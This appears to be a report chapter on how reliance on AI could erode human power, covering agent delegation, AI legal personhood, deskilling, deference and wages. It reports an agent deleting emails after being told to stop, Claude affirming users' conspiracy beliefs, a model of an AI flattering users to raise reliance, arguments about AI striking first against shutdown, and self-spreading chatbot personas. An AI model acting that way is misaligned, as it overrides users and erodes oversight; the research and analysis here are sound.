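When AI acts first and reports afterwards, people set limits and intervene if they notice something wrong. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, sets rules for purchases by AI agents and shows how easily people can move to this arrangement from approving each action. A shopper who is present approves the exact basket before the agent pays, but one who wants to do something else can sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets for under $200 each as soon as they go on sale. In January 2026 Google added a wider standard, developed with retailers including Walmart and Target, to let agents handle a purchase from search to payment.

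Many shoppers may give AI agents buying instructions in advance because it is convenient, but some sellers object. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Shoppers may also have to pay for an agent's bad purchase, because under a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

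Programmers have handed more decisions to AI than shoppers have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so at least some of them had replaced routine approval with closer attention to what mattered. The company has separately reported that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests. It now offers a mode in which an AI classifier screens the actions in the user's place.

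Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. People might therefore have more control if AI systems asked for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, rather than every time.

Limits on what an AI system may do also have to work in practice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. By her account, it started deleting them without approval and kept going after she messaged it to stop, so she ran to her computer to shut it down. The agent had lost her instruction to wait when it condensed its record of a long session. An email program that required her click for every deletion would have stopped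 it.

AI agents have also begun to manage people, mostly on a small scale. In April 2026 the testing company Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent in charge of choosing stock and hiring staff, though Andon Labs remained the legal employer. In larger firms, the change so far is mostly that people supervise automated systems. The same EconoTimes article describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which workers spent more time supervising such systems and less time operating processes by hand.

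Even Google DeepMind has not fully handed coding over to AI, though AI writes most of its production code and few organisations have better tools or a stronger motive to take people out of the process. The company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Steering might mean redesigning a feature or typing one sentence, so the figure doesn't show how much control people kept.

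### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website. Rama promised it would make public tenders free of corruption.

Diella had much less power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. In October 2026 the economy minister was still announcing when AI would be used in procurement, as the Albanian broadcaster Abc News reported in *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. In November Diella presented the planned procurement reform in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

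Rama then said the government was ready to start building the new system. Under his plan, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would gather companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of bids. The government's summary says humans will still make the decisions. So more than a year after its appointment, Albania's AI minister was at most a future adviser.

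The more immediate danger is that officials could use Diella to hide their own misconduct. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. The agency that created Diella has been under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a report by the journalism network OCCRP, relayed by 24 ore. If Diella one day evaluates bids, the people who choose its criteria and data will hold much of the power. A losing bidder may find it harder to accuse software of favouritism than to accuse an official.

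An elected person could also keep the office and let AI make the decisions. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 on a promise to do this with a chatbot, and lost badly. Existing law would have allowed it. Voters stopped him, but they may become more willing to accept such an arrangement if AI systems come to govern well. That prospect led the heads of AI companies to argue in November 2026 about whether people should ever hand over such power.

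### Legal personhood and property

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, so the term doesn't imply consciousness. An AI system with this status could keep what it earned and hire people in its own name, without an owner who could take the money.

Legislators have mostly moved to forbid legal personhood for AI. Idaho ruled it out in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property, running companies and marrying. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one, and by 2020 the Parliament saw no need for it. Saudi Arabia came closest to granting such a status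 when it announced in 2017 that a robot called Sophia had become a citizen, but the announcement was essentially publicity.

One reason to refuse AI systems legal personhood is that companies could use it to escape blame. When a chatbot gave an Air Canada passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

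A ban may not close every route. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already let someone set up a company, put software in control of it and then withdraw as its last member. The company would be the legal person, and the software would make its decisions. Courts have not settled whether this works. In a simpler arrangement, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024 to support a chatbot called Truth Terminal, which later became associated with cryptocurrency worth millions. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the funds, so the chatbot legally owned nothing.

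### Would rights for AI make people safer?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some legal rights for AI would protect people. The law now treats AI systems as property, so people may switch them off, retrain them or take everything they produce. In their account, a capable system that expects this treatment and has goals that conflict with human goals has little to lose by attacking first. People who understand this have a reason to strike before it does. Both sides would prefer peace, but they face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two scan firms.

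Salib and Goldstein doubt that a promise not to switch AI systems off would be enough, because people would gain nothing from keeping it and AI systems would have little reason to believe it. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI system could then work for pay and keep what it earned. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and an attack would sacrifice all future exchanges. These rights would also bring duties, since people could sue an AI system that broke a contract.

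Whether trade protects people from an AI system depends on how much they have to offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trade with people is worth 3 a year to the system, that it expects ten years of trade, and that a successful attack would gain it 20 once. Trade would bring 30 in total, so the system keeps the peace. If machines learn to do most of what people were selling, trade might be worth only 1 a year, or 10 in total. Attacking would then be the better choice, so the protection would fail just when AI was most capable.

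Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specializing and buying the rest from others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is worth more in surgery. The principle implies that some trade would remain worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned from it. If AI workers became cheap to copy, their time would no longer be scarce as the surgeon's is, and people would have to compete with them for energy and land.

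A contract with an AI system needs identifiable parties, and it is unclear who owes the debt when the system has a thousand copies or its developer retrains it. Courts would also need the power to enforce judgments against systems that might be richer and more capable than the state.

The most serious objection concerning gradual disempowerment is that giving AI systems property rights could contribute to it even if the rights prevented conflict. AI systems that traded peacefully and kept their earnings could come to own a large part of the economy and to finance lobbying. A legislature that wanted to reverse this would have to cancel contracts on which people's savings and jobs depended. It would also be threatening to take the AI systems' property, which would bring back the motive for conflict that the rights were supposed to remove.

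## What reliance does to skill, judgement and culture

The evidence for lost skill, deference and cultural change is very different for each, though writers on dependence often treat them as one problem. A hospital's radiologists could lose the ability to read scans alone, or they could keep it but go along with the AI out of habit. Practice would help only in the first case. AI could also change which ideas spread, if it writes and passes on enough of what people read, and testing radiologists would not detect that change.

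### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. From then on, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the system was on. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

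Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

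But other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more often male, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers couldn't adjust for that because nobody had recorded how long doctors spent looking.

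The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination also barely changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The results with the AI switched on are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before the system arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the AI may not have helped much, as in an earlier randomized trial of similar systems that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

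It would also be surprising for AI to erase decades of skill in three months. In discounting other explanations for the drop, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it. Such a lapse of attention might pass after a few weeks of working without AI. Whether the doctors lost skill or focus wouldn't matter to a patient whose adenoma they missed, but it would matter a great deal to a hospital that wanted to know whether its staff could manage without AI.

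A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes work by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre over three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. These results call for some caution because developers of the AI system were on the study team and one centre may not be typical. Still, the two studies together leave open whether AI deskills experienced endoscopists.

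### Learning a skill with AI's help

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools new to them. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

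Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. This is worrying because companies increasingly want programmers to check code that AI has written. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Some developers spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. A current AI system would probably save more time, which would make delegation more tempting.

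How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, developers kept thinking about the problem, either by asking for explanations or by asking only about concepts and writing the code themselves. Average scores for these patterns were between 65% and 86%. In the other three, developers left the writing or the debugging to the AI, and average scores were between 24% and 39%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the patterns with higher scores.

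The harm extends beyond programming. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but once it was taken away they did worse and gave up more often. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for help more when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. That comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one, because people who ask for help may already be struggling.

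These experiments mostly measure what happens minutes after the help ends. A person who has just lost a tool may do badly because they are annoyed or out of rhythm, and recover by the next day. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people again months later.

Other results are reassuring. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse than other students once it was taken away. A version of the AI that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, by Karny and colleagues, AI helped people while they were using it and had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

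*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews this research and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. This range fits the explanation that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and don't when the AI does it. In the review, that explanation is a strong candidate but not established, because none of the experiments randomly assigned who did the thinking. No study of general-purpose assistants has followed people's everyday use at scale and then tested what the same people could do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found in field data that newer cohorts practise a skill differently, but could not establish that AI caused the change.

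If the explanation is right, a society could lose a skill without any expert getting worse at it. The experts would retire and their successors would never have learned it, because AI now does the beginner's tasks that used to teach it. Kulveit and colleagues add that this can start before AI is good enough to take over. A student who expects AI to read scans in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has little reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage makes AI more necessary.

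Some lost skills don't matter much. Few people can navigate by the stars, and most are better off with satellite navigation. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects the losses to reach critical thinking, decision-making and even the ability to care for one another. The experiments don't come close to showing this. They test narrow tasks that were new to the participants, whereas people make decisions and look after friends every day, with or without AI.

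### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

People can also stop using a skill they still have. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) was the first large study of how this happens in everyday AI use. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

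The researchers looked for conversations that could distort one of three things:

- A person's beliefs about reality. In some conversations Claude agreed that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against the user.
- A person's value judgements. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude pronounced their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users themselves cared about.
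- A person's actions. Claude wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

To protect privacy, AI did most of the reading. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater could call every severe case moderate and still pass.

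Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot behaved as Claude did and had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe distortion of beliefs.

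Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. The average for all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who talks to Claude mainly about their marriage.

The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a bigger claim. Users who wanted moral verdicts usually asked about the same dispute repeatedly, with less escalation. Few users pushed back, and in most of these conversations they sought to defer to Claude rather than having it impose itself on them.

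### Potential harm and measured harm

The ratings measure the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users truly valued or what they did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows. Every appointment therefore has the potential for harm, but a good doctor doesn't cause any. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message may send it and be glad they did.

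The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of harmful belief in 0.048% of conversations and of harmful action in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The true figures are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. But even a perfect count wouldn't show how much of the harm was due to AI. People also take friends' advice and send messages they regret, and they believed in conspiracies before chatbots existed. Measuring AI's share would take an experiment comparing similar people with and without Claude, and this study had no such comparison.

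The apparent rise over time comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models but built up over months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, if Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would click thumbs down over bad code, and personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

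In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion than to conversations in general. Approval was much lower where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. But it remained above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that relied on these ratings would learn about the messages users regretted but not about the false beliefs.

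Training on ratings could therefore make the problem worse, so Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that score Claude's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a harmful kind of deference, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did little to change how often the answers encouraged this deference. On this evidence, training neither pushes Claude strongly towards encouraging deference nor does much to prevent it.

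### An adviser rewarded for approval

Common sense suggests that an AI that can only talk is safe, because people can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this can fail. In each round, a person follows the AI's advice with probability ε, which is their level of reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The level changes from one round to the next:

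new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades when nothing maintains it. Someone who at first checks an assistant's driving directions, and a year later follows every turn without knowing the route, has moved from a low ε to a high one, even though their destination hasn't changed.

The AI receives approval in each round and aims to maximize the total. It can give the most helpful answer, which leaves reliance unchanged, or a slightly less helpful one that increases reliance, for example through flattery. The model assumes that people who rely on the AI more also approve of it more, because they second-guess it less. Under this assumption, flattery lowers approval in the current round but raises it in every later round.

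Oberman's example shows how the length of the relationship can determine whether an AI flatters a user. Approval is measured in points, and reliance is assumed not to fade. A flattering message loses the AI 10 points but raises a new user's reliance from 0 to 1%, which gains it 1 extra point in each later round. The AI values each round 5% less than the one before. If its memory is wiped after 15 rounds, flattery in the first round brings gains in 14 later rounds, worth 9.7 points in total. That is less than the 10 points lost, so the AI never flatters. With 16 rounds, the gains are worth 10.2 points, so it does flatter.

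If the relationship never ends, the first flattering message is worth 19 points. By Oberman's formula, the AI keeps flattering until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. If it discounts each round by only 1%, it continues until that figure reaches about 90%. The AI has the same goal in both cases but looks further ahead in the second.

Testing an AI system only once, before release, can miss this problem. A tester might confirm that no single message can shift a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. In the model, every message passes this test even as reliance keeps rising. A fixed cap on reliance would limit how much control a person can lose from then on, and wiping the AI's memory often enough would remove its incentive to flatter. Neither would undo what the advice had already led the person to do, and both would make the AI less useful.

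The model is deliberately simple. People in it either follow advice or ignore it, and never reason from it. A driver shown an odd detour, for example, can't guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. People's preferences and their ability to manage alone also never change. Adding a gradual loss of skill would make the outlook worse, because wiping the AI's memory would not bring the skill back.

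Whether real AI systems behave like this depends on how companies train them. If a system is rewarded separately for each answer, building reliance for next month doesn't increase its reward. A system trained for long-term subscriptions would come much closer to the model. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected fit the assumption that approval and deference go together, but they don't show that one causes the other.

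### Do assistants support independence?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI assistants respond when a user's independence is at stake. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions, and covers six assistant behaviours that might support it. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. The researchers sent these messages to 25 models, and another AI model graded the replies.

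| Behaviour | What the imaginary user did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | 24% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposed a personal or professional relationship | 33% |
| Encourage learning | Asked for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Defer important decisions | Asked the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Correct misinformation | Included one false claim in a long paragraph | 40% |
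| Avoid value manipulation | Held an unusual value that made a choice costly | 42% |

The typical failures were mundane. When students asked for hints, models explained every step and then gave the answer. When users asked whether to quit their jobs, models gave caveats but ended with a recommendation.

As models became more capable, some scores rose and others fell. Twelve older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while the newest models from several companies scored between 62% and 81% on this measure. Claude's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for versions of Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for versions of Claude 4. Companies can therefore build assistants that maintain these boundaries, since at least one already has.

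These scores depend on contestable judgements about what independence requires. An expert who sends a vague question may want a quick guess and find clarifying questions tiresome. A lonely user may see no loss of agency in having an AI friend. Whether willing deference is bad is a separate question. Each test used one English message and one reply, whereas dependence builds up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade some of the replies, and the people disagreed with each other more than the AI grader disagreed with their average. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn companies not to treat the scores as a target. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the results are better evidence that the behaviours vary than of how today's assistants behave.

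### Ideas that need no human host

People who keep all their skills and make their own judgements can still live among ideas that AI has selected. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which beliefs, stories and customs compete to be copied. Some spread because they help people, such as recipes and methods for settling disputes, while others spread by exploiting fear or vanity.

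Until now, both kinds have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage a harmful idea can do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had thousands of followers in the nineteenth century and now has almost none. A society whose ideology ruins its farms and armies tends to lose out to its neighbours. This protection is slow and cruel, and it has never prevented atrocities, but it makes it hard for a thoroughly anti-human idea to last.

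AI could weaken the limit on how much a culture can harm its people. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so ideas might spread because these systems reproduce them easily, regardless of the ideas' effect on people. Competition between societies would also protect people less. If machines ran the farms and armies, a country could beat its neighbours even if its people were miserable.

Kulveit and colleagues make a second argument, which doesn't require ideas to spread without people. AI can produce and test variations of a message far faster than people can, and so find more addictive entertainment or more persuasive conspiracy theories. Societies usually learn to resist a new kind of manipulation, as most people learned to ignore spam, but this takes years. If new kinds appeared every month, people might never catch up. This argument is easier to believe than the first because advertisers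 and social media companies already test messages this way.

Their main example of an idea that suits machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

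Sydney shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through published text, but not that it can spread or last without people. Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually train their models not to imitate it. An idea that existed only among AI systems would also need someone to pay for the computers, so the owners of those computers could limit it unless AI systems could pay for themselves. The strongest form of the cultural argument therefore depends on people losing their economic influence first.

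### AI-written text and its readers

AI already produces a great deal of culture. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but that people wrote about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Both figures are rough because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. Most AI-written articles probably reach few readers, and so have little effect on culture unless other AI systems train on them.

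There is better evidence that AI changes how people express themselves. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in academic talks used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which the opinions people expressed in writing shifted towards those of an opinionated language model when they wrote with it. They also cite research in which people who wrote with AI produced work that was more alike.

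AI can already influence what people say and believe, for good as well as bad. A fashion for "delve" is harmless, and Sturgeon and colleagues cite a study in which conversations with AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. None of this research tests whether harmful ideas now last longer than they used to, as the selection argument predicts.

### The protests over GPT-4o

People's attachment to particular models tests the argument more directly. Kulveit and colleagues expected AI companions to spread because affection and patience are scarce among people and easy for AI to supply. In Claude conversations that showed strong attachment, Sharma and colleagues found that users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept files of shared memories so the relationship could continue in a new conversation. Some users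 of other chatbots say they began with practical tasks and became attached without meaning to.

OpenAI discovered how strong this attachment could be in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner, from ChatGPT. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much. Many users were furious about the model's removal, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite petitions and more protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

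Users' protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, so a model's appeal to its users can affect how long it survives. But this is the familiar kind of selection, in which products last because people like them, and OpenAI eventually switched the model off. Most users had already moved to newer models by then, so they were not attached to GPT-4o in particular, though they may have been attached to having an AI system.

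A stranger case comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In September 2025 the writer Adele Lopez described a family of mystical characters that had emerged in ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o. The characters encouraged users to post text online that could bring out the same character in other people's chatbots, and some users did so enthusiastically. Lopez gathered her examples from public posts, so nobody knows how common this was or how many users were playing along. It isn't clear that the characters did their users any good. They spread partly because AI systems could reproduce them so easily, though users still had to copy and paste the text.

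## What happens to people's bargaining power when their work is not needed

People can push back against a company or government more easily while it needs their work and money. In the United States, pay for work has long been about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to argue that the economy serves people largely because people do most of its work and most of its buying. They make a similar argument about governments, which need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to.

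### Workers as customers

A café owner tries to please customers because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. If AI did that work, their pay would stop. Unless they had another income, they would buy less, and firms would have less reason to make what they want.

People would also find it harder to steer the economy on purpose. Strikes and moral refusals to work for a company achieve little if the employer can switch to AI workers, and a boycott by people with little to spend barely affects a company's sales.

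In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that firms could still find customers if ordinary people became poor. Governments want weapons and territory, a rich owner might want to colonize Mars, and companies can sell each other land, energy and computing power. A café that relied on ordinary customers would close, while landlords and energy companies could earn more than ever. No single firm could prevent this by keeping its staff on, because its workers spend nearly all their wages at other firms.

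How badly people fare depends on what they can live on besides wages. In relative disempowerment, they might live well on dividends or state payments while a growing part of the economy served AI operations that had nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues note that some goods could still be abundant, so a family might have plenty of free entertainment but struggle to pay for heating.

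### An illustration: wages that rise before they fall

Automation can raise wages for years before it lowers them. In an invented example, an economy needs one hour of work on each of 100 tasks to produce one unit of output. It has 1,000 hours of human work and 4,500 hours of machine time. People can do every task, but machines can do only the automated ones. An hour's wage is what one more hour of human work would add to output.

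With 80 tasks automated, people do the other 20, and their 1,000 hours are enough for 50 units. The machines have time to spare, so only extra human work could raise output, and extra machine time is worth nothing. Another unit would take 20 more human hours, so people earn 0.05 units an hour, or all 50 units in total.

With 90 tasks automated, only ten still need people. If people did only those ten, their hours would be enough for 100 units of output, but the machine hours would be enough for only 50. Some people therefore go back to tasks that machines can also do. Human and machine hours are then interchangeable at the margin, and the combined 5,500 hours make 55 units. A human hour is worth the same as a machine hour, 0.01 units, so labour earns 10 of the 55 units, or 18%.

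| Tasks automated | Output | Wage per hour | Labour's share | Output if half the workers strike | Output if all strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.02 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 50 | 0.05 | 100% | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 55 | 0.01 | 18% | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.01 | 18% | 50 | 45 |

Nearly all of the fall happens when the number of automated tasks goes from 81 to 82. Before that, a worker's wage would have risen fivefold, so good wages are little evidence that people's position is safe.

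The strike columns show that wages and bargaining power need not move together. A strike by half the workers halves output when 80 tasks are automated, but reduces it by only 9% when 90 are. A strike by everyone would still stop production, because ten tasks need people, so workers as a whole keep some implicit influence until the last task is automated. But they would have to organize far more than half the workforce to use it, and an employer could prevent that by paying a minority well.

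More machines can reverse the fall in wages. If the economy with 90 automated tasks had 10,000 machine hours, human work would be scarce again. Output would be 100, and the wage would be 0.1, twice the wage with 80 tasks automated. But with all 100 tasks automated, the wage stays at 0.01 no matter how many machines there are.

### Two models of full automation

The illustration simplifies a model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. In the full model, wages still rise and then fall, but they fall less suddenly because firms can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

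Over time, wages depend on whether society automates tasks faster than it builds machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If some tasks always remain too complex to automate, wages can keep rising at roughly the pace of the past century. If machines learn to do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but the rest remain hard to automate, so wages collapse and then recover once there are enough machines. Workers living through this collapse could not easily tell whether wages would recover.

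Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI already exists and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, an economist who has advised Anthropic since May 2025, distinguishes work that economic growth requires, such as producing energy and food, from work that people value but growth doesn't require, such as live performance. In this world, AI eventually takes part in all of the essential work. Some of the other work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

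In this model, a person can earn no more than it would cost to do their work by computer. As the economy grows while human abilities stay the same, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This could take a long time. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, so the computers would match at most 100,000 brains, though such comparisons are very rough.

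Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. The proof is a thought experiment in which a group of people set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, people would stay out of the zone only if their work earned at least as much outside it. In the illustration, labour likewise earns 10 units with full automation and 10 with none. Korinek and Suh's collapse is a fall from the peak, so the two results are compatible. But Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power at all. Today's workers already benefit from computers, so the result doesn't guarantee that they would keep today's wages.

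The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. Farmers in a zone without AI would need land, and a data centre operator might pay more for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh find that scarce natural resources can make wages fall further. The scarcity of land and energy will therefore heavily affect whether people who lose their bargaining power at work also become poor.

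### Jobs and pay so far

Labour's share of income has fallen in the United States, though AI can't have caused most of the decline. The official series for businesses outside farming fell to 52.8% in spring 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000, and the latest figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). By another measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

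These figures make the 60% in Kulveit and colleagues' argument look less stable than they suggest, although their measure is different. The decline started long before modern AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates it to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that labour's share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. AI could be responsible for at most the last few percentage points. Economists disagree about how much of the longer decline comes from automation, workers' weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

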